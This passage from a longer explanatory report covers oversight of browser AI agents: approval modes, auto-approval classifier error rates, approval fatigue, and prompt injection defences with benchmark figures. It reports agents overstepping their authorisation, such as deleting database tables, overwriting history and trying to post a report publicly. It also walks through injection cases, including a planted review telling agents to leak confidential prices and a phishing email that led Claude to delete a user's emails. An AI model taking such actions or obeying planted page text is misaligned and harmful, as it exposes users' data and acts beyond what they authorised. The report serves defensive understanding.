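Drafts are the simplest way to do this. The agent prepares the quote request and leaves it in the drafts folder, where the analyst reads it and clicks Send. This keeps wrong emails from reaching the suppliers, provided she reads the drafts. But it also gives her another job every morning, and after a two-week holiday she returns to ten drafts that may all be out of date. Drafts work best when there are few of them and she can check each one quickly.

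Spot checks take less time. Checking every fifth run takes 26 minutes in the example and limits how long a permanent page change can go unnoticed. But spot checks miss most isolated mistakes and can't undo emails already sent, so they suit tasks that only read pages better than tasks that send messages. The analyst can also check the first run after a model update or website redesign, if she hears about it.

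To check every result without taking up her time, she could set an alert in her spreadsheet that highlights any price differing by more than 10% from the previous one. That would catch the error in which the agent multiplied Brightwell's monthly price by twelve, raising the recorded price from $216 to $252. It would miss the old offer of $204, which differs by less than 6%. A tighter limit would catch both but would also flag more genuine price changes. With three prices in each of 65 runs, an alert that is wrong 2% of the time would produce about four false alarms. Putting the rule in the spreadsheet is better than asking the agent whether its result looks unusual, because an agent that has misread the page may not notice anything wrong.

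Limits on an unattended run's actions give stronger protection when something outside the model enforces them. The analyst can tell the agent to send at most three emails, but the agent could misunderstand or ignore that instruction. If she hasn't given it access to her email account, it can't send any from there. OpenAI lets personal users manage the permissions of connected apps, and lets workplace administrators restrict which actions an app can take. But a task with narrow permissions may stop before it is finished. The analyst can make this less annoying by scheduling one run to collect the prices and starting a second prompt herself when she wants to request quotes.

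An expiry date limits how long a forgotten task keeps running. In ChatGPT, she could set the price comparison to end after a quarter, then review its pages, instructions and permissions before renewing it. In products without this setting, she could use a calendar reminder instead, but the task will keep running if she ignores it. An expiry date, however, may stop a useful task in the week she needs it. That risk is usually acceptable for a task that sends emails in her name, but a reminder is safer for a monitor that warns her when a contract is about to renew.

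## How approval works before an action

Leaving a quote request in the drafts folder gives the analyst one chance to stop a mistake. The products also have their own checks, some of which apply before the agent opens the supplier's portal. Suppose she again asks the agent to fill in the portal's quote form and stop before submitting it. Up to six checks can limit what the agent does: her administrator's lists of sites, her own permission for the portal, her approval of a plan, her approval of single actions, a rule that a few actions always need her consent, and the product's ban on certain others.

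### From the administrator's list to a single click

Administrators set the first limits, which users can't override. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, these include an allowlist of approved sites and a blocklist. In August 2026, the Claude in Chrome extension was on by default for Team plans and off by default for Enterprise plans. The browser in Claude's desktop app has a separate setting, so employees may still be able to use Claude to browse if an administrator turns off only the extension.

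According to *Gemini in Chrome*, Google's undated guide for administrators, Gemini in Chrome needs two settings at companies that use Google's products, one for the Gemini app and one in Chrome's policies. Google Cloud says administrators can also turn on auto browse by policy.

The analyst decides whether Claude may use the portal. If she always allows it, Claude can take many actions there without asking again. According to OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026), a Spanish report, the ChatGPT extension still asked about each new site after the October update but let users allow all sites. Gemini chooses the sites itself, and Google warns that it may share the user's personal information with them. Gemini asks for confirmation before visiting certain banking or medical sites. 9to5Google reports that Chrome identifies these sites by checking each address against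 a fixed list. The check works the same way every time, but a supplier's portal with confidential prices is unlikely to be on the list.

A plan shows the analyst what the agent intends to do. Gemini presents one before it begins, and the user clicks "Start Task" if it is correct. If the agent mistakenly plans to request quotes from all three suppliers, she can correct that before anyone receives a message. But the plan comes too early to show later mistakes, such as the agent reading 3 April as 4 March.

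That mistake might show up when the agent asks about a single action. Google says Gemini aims to ask before it submits a web form or changes the user's data, in addition to asking about messages and calendar events. Gemini should therefore stop before clicking the last button, even if the analyst forgot to mention it. This safeguard is less certain than the list of sensitive sites because the agent first has to recognise that a click is important. Google lists completing a purchase without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes.

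| | Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | ChatGPT extension, June and October 2026 | Gemini in Chrome, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Allowlist, blocklist and a switch for the extension | Workspace settings can affect availability | Settings for Gemini and auto browse (undated guides) |
| Site permission | Once, always or never | Once, always, all sites or never | Gemini picks the sites and aims to ask about sensitive ones |
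| Plan | Only in the classic panel, with manual approval | Not described | The user reviews it and starts the task |
| Single actions | The user or an AI check, depending on the mode | Confirmations mentioned but not listed | Gemini aims to ask before messages, forms, data changes and events |
| Always needs consent | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering sensitive information | Using browsing history | Gemini may have the user finish payments, accept terms and create accounts |
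| Forbidden | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions, investment trades and others | Sites on the user's blocklist | Tasks that Gemini recognises as harmful or against Google's policy |

The ChatGPT extension's documentation covers approval of single actions in the least detail. OKdiario quotes the extension's Chrome Web Store listing as promising that it will always ask before moving files, as it does for browsing history. OpenAI explains much more about its cloud browser. As of November 2026, permission to visit a site in that browser is separate from permission to take a consequential action there, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. A user can let ChatGPT approve websites automatically, pausing only if an address looks unsafe, and it will still ask before it pays. The extension may not have the same rule.

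### Claude's three modes

In August 2026, users of Claude in Chrome could choose between three modes: "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". The mode determined who checked an ordinary action.

Manual approval works differently in Claude's two side panels. In the classic panel, Claude writes a plan that names the websites and the approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works independently within it and asks before going outside it or taking certain sensitive actions. In the newer Cowork panel, Claude may ask a question or two to clarify the task, but it doesn't write a plan for approval. Instead, it asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website or deny it.

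Automatic approval replaces most of those questions with an AI check. The Cowork panel started in this mode in August, and Anthropic still described it as the default on 21 November. By then, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers had the panel, Pro subscribers were getting it gradually, and Enterprise users had it if an administrator had enabled Cowork in the cloud. Someone who opens Claude in that panel and types a request without changing the mode has therefore accepted automatic approval, perhaps without noticing the menu.

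With "Skip all approvals", neither the user nor an automatic check reviews the actions, and Anthropic says in its guide that Claude doesn't pause to ask. But Anthropic also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including entering potentially sensitive information into a website. It doesn't explain which rule applies when Claude reaches a form that requires a tax number, so it's unclear whether Claude would stop to ask or carry on.

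Anthropic's pages also differ on whether Claude can enter such information at all. The permissions guide from August allows it with consent, while the safety guide from November lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude is prohibited from doing. Neither defines sensitive data precisely. Claude might therefore ask the analyst for approval to enter a contact person's details in her form, or it might leave the field for her to fill in. She should assume that Claude won't ask in the skip mode, and should avoid using that mode for sensitive forms.

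The August list of forbidden actions is stricter than users might expect. It includes permanent deletions, including those of emails, so under that version an agent cleaning up an inbox could not permanently delete spam even if the user was present and willing to approve it.

### Automatic approval, step by step

Anthropic says Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the Claude Code version in more detail. The description below draws on that article, so some details may differ in the browser.

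When Claude opens the supplier's offer, a separate program scans the text for signs of prompt injection before Claude proposes anything. If the program finds any, it adds a warning to Claude's context.

Claude then proposes an action, such as typing a date into the form. A classifier, here an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, compares the proposal with what the analyst asked for. In Claude Code, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, because they might lead it to accept a bad action. It also doesn't receive the files and pages Claude has read, because they could contain hostile instructions.

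As of November 2026, the check in the browser also has access to the latest screenshot. This should help it identify that a button marked "Continue" submits the form. But it also exposes the check to page content, which Anthropic avoided in the design for Claude Code.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a filter makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information and reasons about it before deciding. On ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and 0.4% remained blocked after the second stage. However, the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

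If the classifier allows the action, Claude carries it out without asking the analyst. If the classifier blocks it, Claude tries another way or asks her. Repeated blocks bring back manual approval. In Claude Code, this happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, but Anthropic gives no number for Claude in Chrome.

The hardest part is deciding what the user has authorised. Anthropic tells the classifier to treat anything Claude chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of its examples, a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this because the job may belong to someone else. The analyst could face the same problem if she asked Claude to withdraw "the old quote request" and the portal listed three.

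The check is likely to catch some mistakes on the quote form more reliably than others. She told Claude not to submit, so a click on the submit button contradicts her request, and the classifier has a good chance of blocking it. Mistakenly typing 4 March into the date field is harder to catch because it matches her request to fill in the delivery date. To detect the error, the classifier would need information about what the offer said and how this supplier writes dates.

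### How often the check is wrong

The classifier can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and its earlier description of the design give several error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports another test by researchers from HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich. All of these figures come from Claude Code.

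| What the test used | Missed dangerous actions | False alarms | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees | Not measured | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% | Not measured | Anthropic |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7%, after improvements | Not given | Anthropic |
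| A clearly dangerous command, shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given | Anthropic |
| 253 actions in deliberately varied and often vague tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% | BestHub |

The miss rates range from 5.7% to 81% because the tests gave the classifier different kinds of actions to judge. Sending a password to an unknown website looks wrong whatever the user requested. In the test by the Hong Kong and Zurich researchers, whether an action was dangerous depended more on what the user meant. They gave Claude 128 versions of four maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling a job, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. An AI judge labelled the actions, and people checked some of the labels.

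That 81% covers the whole system, including actions that bypass the classifier. In Claude Code, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, partly because programmers can review them in version control, which keeps earlier versions. A browser agent has no equivalent for a form it has sent to a supplier. The study is still a useful warning about vague requests, but we can infer little about Claude in Chrome from its exact figure.

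The 17% miss rate comes from a small sample of real mistakes, about nine misses among 52 actions. Given statistical uncertainty alone, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but then treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user had never mentioned.

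A 17% miss rate does not mean that 17% of runs go wrong. Suppose an agent attempts one dangerous action in every 100 runs of a task, and the check misses 17% of them:

0.01 × 0.17 = 0.0017

That is about one run in 590. The result depends heavily on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, and the analyst doesn't know that rate for her own tasks.

False alarms matter more on long jobs. At a rate of 0.4%, the check would wrongly block about two of the 482 tool calls that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged per task on OSWorld 2.0, and Claude could probably find another way to do those steps. At 19.8%, it would wrongly block about 95, and the job would soon go back to manual approval.

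An action can do damage even when it matches the user's request. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One overwrote a source file and the other deleted three tables from a database. The researchers propose running a command in a sealed test environment first and showing the approver a report of what changed. In both examples, the report revealed the damage and the agent then finished the task safely. The median review took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report. But a message to a supplier can't be tested this way unless the supplier offers a test version of its portal.

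When Anthropic released Claude in Chrome, it published results on prompt injection, but not on how often the agent misreads dates or does more than it was asked. The analyst therefore has no published rate for the mistakes she is most likely to see.

### What people do when an agent asks

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. An earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve.

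The better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a project set up for the study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run the command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

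Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Auto mode blocked it in 937 cases, including 800 where the tester had approved it. Testers rejected it in only six cases where auto mode allowed it, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early on about five in six testers approved the command. They may also have approved it because the project wasn't theirs and they had little to lose, and some may not have understood it.

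Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison, and the study compared the check with ordinary clicking rather than careful review. In an earlier article, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Both can be true, because the analyst may read three questions about an important quote more closely than a paid tester reads the fifty-first question about someone else's code.

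Data from real sessions show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the people and tasks in the two groups may have differed, and an AI model graded the harm.

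Many users also skip approval prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in the mode that bypasses permissions. The strongest practical argument for automatic approval is probably that it adds a check for users who have turned manual approval off.

### Experience and interruptions

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new Claude Code users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). After about 750 sessions, the share was above 40% (Blockchain News). Users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%.

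These two changes could both occur because experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when they see a problem. They may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more corrections. In addition, people who disliked the tool probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, so those who get that far are a selected group.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by the Greek Courier, Anthropic warns that part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users changing this setting to suit themselves. From version 2.1.283, sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code instead start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would also start new sessions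 in auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans. If a future study finds more automatic approval, it will therefore be weaker evidence of trust, because many users will never have chosen the setting.

Office users may behave differently from programmers, but it's hard to predict how. A question such as "Send this message to Calder?" is easier to judge than a long computer command, so an office worker may catch more mistakes. But programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, and many know what a risky command looks like. The analyst can't take back a quote request that the supplier has already read, and she may have little idea what a website will do after a click.

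### What an approval question needs to show

People seem to respond differently to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous. Still, a plan gives people something they can disagree with, while a request to click a button often makes little sense by itself.

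Users may still want to change a plan after approving it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants used Magentic-UI, a research system that lets users review a plan and then shows each action with a linked screenshot. They ran three tasks at once, to encourage the kind of multitasking people do at work. Some changed the plan only after the system had given its "Final Answer". Seeing a result can show people what they should have asked for. That is fine for a price comparison, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a message.

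A request to approve a single action can also hide the action's consequences. Suppose the agent copies Calder's confidential discount into a draft, and ten steps later asks to send the draft to Northfield. The analyst may approve the message because she did want to contact Northfield. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests approval screens for this kind of problem. In the study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, with 20 people assigned to each of four screens. One screen is a conventional request, and another adds the exact details of the action. The other two contain the same facts about policy and history, but one lists earlier events by time and the other links them to the consequence of approving. For the analyst, the linked version would show the discount next to the Send button.

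How users give approval also matters. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 participants did web tasks themselves and also oversaw an agent doing them, on pages with manipulative designs. When overseeing the agent, participants approved an action by letting the playback continue and disagreed by skipping it. Under this arrangement, someone who looks away for a moment approves whatever happens. An approval request that waits for a click at least guarantees a pause, even if the user doesn't read it.

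A good test also has to count needless refusals, because a user could stop every dangerous action by denying everything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) therefore mixed 11 actions that the task required with 7 that went too far. Afterwards, participants reviewed the actions that had run and marked those they hadn't wanted. They also rated how much work the process was and how in control they felt, both of which affect whether people keep using a safeguard.

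### When the analyst should be asked

There is a strong case for automatic checks when an agent takes many small steps. Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier as it would a person, and in Anthropic's experiment its block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. It can also stop a plausible mistake that nobody was watching for. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

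But the classifier doesn't have all the information the analyst has. Her company may have agreed not to contact Northfield until Friday, or Calder may have promised a better price by phone. If the company had made that agreement, a careful human would stop a message to Northfield on Wednesday, but the classifier would have no basis for blocking it if she had asked for quotes from all three suppliers.

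She also loses a chance to learn how the agent works. If it asked to type 4 March, she might realise that it reads European dates the American way and add a line to her saved prompt. With automatic approval, she may not find out until the supplier tells her. But she would have to read the question to notice the mistake, and judging by the approval figures, many people probably wouldn't.

Her wording can make automatic approval safer. If she writes "Handle the quote with Calder", the classifier has to infer whether sending is allowed. If she writes "Fill in Calder's quote form, but do not submit it or send any messages", it can check each action against a stated limit. In the Cowork panel, she can also ask Claude to list the sites and values it intends to use and wait for her reply. This partly replaces the missing plan, although the model could still ignore the instruction.

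Anthropic recommends supervising the agent closely or switching to manual approval for work involving money, important files or messages in the user's name. Manual approval is reasonable for one quote form, which might require the analyst to answer 30 approval requests. With 30 forms, she would have 900 requests to answer and would probably stop reading them long before the last one. If she instead checked each completed form against the offer, she would make only 30 decisions.

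## How web pages can misdirect an agent

An outsider can also misdirect an agent on purpose by writing something it will read. Suppose a stranger posts a customer review on Brightwell's price page with instructions for AI agents to send the stranger any confidential prices they can see. The analyst asked only for a price comparison, but her agent reads the review along with the prices, and Calder's confidential offer is open in the next tab. The prompt injection succeeds if the agent follows the instructions and sends the stranger Calder's offer.

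### Why page text can work as an instruction

A language model receives its whole context as one series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The analyst's request, the developer's standing instructions, the prices and the review are all in that series. Developers can label the different parts, and they train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the review, but nothing in the model strictly prevents it from doing so.

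Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, named after the language that programs use to query them. An attacker types a command into a form field, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database treats the contents only as data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation. The NCSC published the article in December 2025.

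An agent has to follow some of the instructions on a page to do its task. If a supplier's portal requires quantities in multiples of twelve, for example, the agent should comply. It therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's request. An attacker can keep trying different wordings until the agent judges wrongly, which makes an attack more dangerous than a chance mistake.

### One bad page among several tabs

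If the agent could see only Brightwell's page and had no logins, the review could do little more than spoil the comparison. It could do much more damage if Calder's offer is in the same context and the agent can also send messages. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic warned about this combination of private data and the ability to act. It also pointed out that text on a public page can affect any agent that reads it, so the stranger doesn't need to know that the analyst exists.

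The same-origin policy normally keeps one website from reading another's data. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested whether this protection holds in seven browsers with AI features, including Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas. On Atlas, their test page obtained content from another site that the browser would normally have blocked. Gemini, Claude and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same kind of theft, but the researchers did not demonstrate it on them. They concluded that the policy in these products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

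Closing the other tabs doesn't remove the problem entirely, since one page can contain material from several sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how a malicious advertisement could try to steal content from the page around it. They also found that some agents could read text that a browser masks on the screen, such as a password.

The safest designs in the researchers' tests gave the agent a limited description of the page in a fixed format, but those agents could do less. Brave, Edge and Firefox had fewer agent features and stronger protection. The researchers particularly cautioned against Claude in Chrome because, as an extension, it can run its own code in web pages. They ran the tests in January and February 2026, about six months before Anthropic made it generally available with additional safeguards.

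### The same prompt every Monday

The review may appear in the twentieth week of the analyst's Monday comparison, long after she has tested the prompt and stopped worrying about it. If the first version doesn't misdirect the agent, the stranger can post another.

Repeated attempts make a large difference in tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a 2025 benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. A single strong attack got through 4.7% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6% of cases, and at least one of a hundred in 63%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a hundred attempts would almost always be enough:

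1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The real figure was much lower, probably because some situations were easy to attack and nearly every attack failed in others. An attacker who has found a weak spot may therefore succeed again quickly, while another may never succeed. In a later test, safeguards reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 was controlling a computer through its screen, attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

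These attempts are deliberate attacks, so each of the analyst's 52 Monday runs counts as an attempt only if someone has put an attack on one of her pages. Anthropic advises users to stop Claude if it suddenly changes the subject or opens an unexpected site, but nobody is watching the Monday run to do this.

An attack might also outlast the page that contained it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the preconditions for planting false information in an assistant's memory, and that information could affect later chats. After such an attack, the analyst would have to find and delete the false memory even if the review had been deleted.

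### What the defences stop and miss

Training is the first defence. Anthropic explained in November 2025 that it shows its models simulated web pages containing attacks and rewards the models for refusing to comply. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that looks for new attacks by trying an idea on a simulated agent, reading the agent's reasoning and improving the attack. OpenAI then trains its real agent to resist the attacks that worked.

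This method gives OpenAI an advantage because outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI reported that the automated attacker found strategies its human testers had missed. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that human researchers consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did. Both companies use human and automated testing, which seems sensible because training mainly helps against attacks that resemble those already found.

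The second defence screens web content for attacks. In Claude in Chrome, probes scan what the model reads and warn it if something looks suspicious. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar check for Gemini that can block actions based on content it identifies as an attack. Parker acknowledges that the check can't flag everything. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase the same instruction in endless ways.

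Screening that recognises the stranger's review as hostile may still miss a subtler one. The claim "Calder has the best price for small teams" could be an honest opinion or a planted falsehood. It contains no command, but the agent might still repeat it as fact in the comparison.

The third defence checks what the agent is about to do. Google's version, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The Critic receives only a description of the action, not the page, so the text of the review can't reach the Critic directly. If the agent proposed to email Calder's offer to a stranger during a price comparison, the mismatch with the user's goal would be obvious grounds for a veto. After repeated vetoes, the agent can hand the task back to the user.

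But just as Claude's automatic check could miss a wrong delivery date, the Critic could miss a wrong price planted by the review, because the analyst asked the agent to enter a price. A check on actions does not protect the user when the harm is in the answer the agent writes in the side panel.

The fourth defence limits which sites a task may touch. In Google's design, the agent has one set of sites it may read and another where it may also click and type. A component that never sees untrusted pages decides which sites are relevant. Chrome can then withhold the rest from the model, including unrelated advertisements embedded in a relevant page. Chrome also checks web addresses the model generates, so the agent can't use them to leak private information.

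If the limit works as intended, the agent could read the three suppliers' pages for the analyst's comparison but type only into her spreadsheet. It would be unable to reach her webmail even if the review misled the model. If she also asks the agent to email the suppliers, her webmail becomes relevant to the task and the limit protects her less. In December 2025, Parker also said that Google had started with a simpler version, which tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Google Cloud has since listed the Critic and the site limits among the protections for auto browse.

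Asking the user for confirmation is the last defence before an agent acts. It works well if the question reveals something she didn't request, such as an email address she has never seen, but badly if she approves without reading. An attacker can also try to stop the agent from asking. In one test before the 2025 pilot, a malicious email posing as a message from the user's employer claimed that no further confirmation was needed, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

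OpenAI recommends narrowing the task so that fewer of these defences are needed. For Atlas, it advised using the agent logged out when a task didn't need an account, and avoiding open-ended requests such as handling an inbox in whatever way seemed best. A logged-out agent can't send a message from the analyst's account, even if it follows the instructions in the review, but it also can't read her negotiated prices.

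### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic has published the most detailed test results for a browser agent. It tested its own products and chose the attacks and grading methods, so the results are better evidence of its own progress than of how it compares with others.

| Test | Before the added safeguards | With them | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 23.6% | 11.2% | 123 test cases in 29 scenarios, with Claude acting without routine approval |
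| Browser-specific attacks, August 2025 | 35.7% | 0% | Four types of attack |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% | An attacker that adapts, with 100 attempts per test environment |
| Opus 4.5 on the harder 2026 test | 17.6% | 16.7% | Screening of page content only |
| Opus 5 on the harder 2026 test | 3.8% | 0% | Screening and action checks |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*. The last two come from the announcement of the general release in August 2026, in which Anthropic also reported an attack success rate of 0.3% against Claude Fable 5 with both safeguards. According to the company, the successful attacks all involved low-severity harm.

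The rows do not form a single trend, because Anthropic changed the models, attacks and grading between tests. For example, in November 2025, improved safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 by more than 80%, from 8.0% to 1.4%. The safeguards available then mostly caught older attacks, and on the harder test the best of them reduced the rate by only about 5%, from 17.6% to 16.7%.

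An earlier score of zero successful attacks did not last. By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original Cowork test succeeded against its latest models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced that test with one that used stronger attacks, and some of those succeeded. The current score of zero is more impressive because professional attackers supplied the attacks for the harder test, but it still covers only attacks they had thought of.

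The Opus 5 system card gives more detail about what appears to be the same harder test. Anthropic used 129 environments that the models had not seen in training and made ten attempts in each. It ran them in Claude Cowork with automatic approval on, and none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. But ten attempts in the same environment are not ten independent tests. If attackers could break through in 2.3% of similar environments, a sample of 129 would still show no successes about one time in twenty:

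(1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 5%

The result therefore does not rule out a small weakness, even against attacks of the kind tested. One attempt in 1,290 succeeded against the older Opus 4.8, or just under 0.08%. Anthropic gives the same figure in its safety guide and warns that the risk is not zero.

The attack success rate of zero applies only with automatic approval. If the analyst switches to manual approval, Claude still screens page content, but she reviews the actions herself in place of the action check. Anthropic doesn't give a success rate for manual approval, and it would depend on how carefully she read each request.

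The model also affects how often attacks succeed, and newer models aren't always more resistant. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, but only 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5. The rate for the earlier Mythos Preview was 5.9%, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also warned that a company building its own browser agent on Claude doesn't get the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Such an agent could be much easier to attack than Claude in Chrome, even with the same model.

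None of these percentages is the risk of reading a web page. A test measures how often an attack works once the agent has met it, while the risk also depends on how often the agent meets one. Suppose that one page in 10,000 contained an attack and that 1% of attacks succeeded:

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That would be one successful attack per million pages. Both numbers are invented, and the first is very hard to estimate because it varies so much from site to site. A supplier's own price page probably contains fewer attacks than a forum where anyone can post. And the rarity of attacks elsewhere won't protect the analyst if someone has planted one on the page her agent reads every Monday.

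### Comparing the companies

Comparisons between companies are harder to find. In Gray Swan's 2025 benchmark, Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, against which attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time. Gray Swan built a newer benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. The scenarios cover coding, computer control and other software tools, so they don't directly test the browser products.

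| Model, mid-2026 | Attack succeeds on the first attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given | 43.9% |

Outsiders helped design the benchmark, but Anthropic ran this comparison and published it in its own system card. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. Any advantage from this difference should have gone to the competitors, so Claude's lead is probably real. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, however, so we can't use it to judge how well the current ChatGPT extension resists attacks.

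VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 included only one robustness score for known attacks through connected apps. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model (higher is better). Google described stronger resistance in Gemini 3 but didn't publish a rate. That doesn't show Gemini is weak, but buyers have to run their own tests or rely on the description of the design.

### Disclosed flaws and the companies' responses

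In one test, OpenAI's AI attacker used a malicious email to misdirect the agent in Atlas. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the email in the inbox led it to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the update to all Atlas users.

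Anthropic's response to the attack that deleted emails was similar. After it added safeguards for the pilot, Claude identified the same message as probable phishing and did not act on it. In both cases, the company found the flaw itself and could test its fix against the original attack, but such a test doesn't show that a differently worded email would also fail.

Outside researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all the companies more than 60 days' notice before publishing their findings. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because the report lacked a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by the time of writing. The researchers mention no fix in their April 2026 account of the flaw in Atlas.

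OpenAI's position has some merit, since a company has to decide which reports describe an attack that would work in practice. But the researchers were pointing to a design weakness. If the agent can carry data between sites whenever an injection succeeds, making injections rarer reduces the risk but leaves the weakness in place. Atlas has since closed, and the study did not cover the ChatGPT extension, so it is unclear whether the extension has the same weakness.

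Users also found problems soon after Atlas launched. Fortune (2025) reported in October that one user had shown that a web page could get the agent to replace the contents of a user's clipboard with a malicious link. The harm would come later, when the user pasted and opened the link. By then the agent might have finished its task, with no sign of a problem in the result. OpenAI referred Fortune to earlier comments by its security chief, Dane Stuckey.

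### Can anyone solve it?

Anthropic's results have led to some optimistic headlines. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* cites zero successful attacks in 129 environments, but notes that this figure depends on automatic approval. Boris Cherny of Anthropic made the narrower claim that Opus 5 was the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic still calls prompt injection a moving target. It says it aims for agents to do valuable work without significant risk from it, a more modest goal than stopping every attack.

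OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. It compares the problem to scams, which persist because scammers keep adapting, and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Brave, a browser company that had earlier disclosed a flaw in Comet, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable, according to Fortune (2025).

David C argues that as long as a model processes instructions and data in the same way, developers can make attacks less likely and less damaging but may never eliminate them as they can with SQL injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

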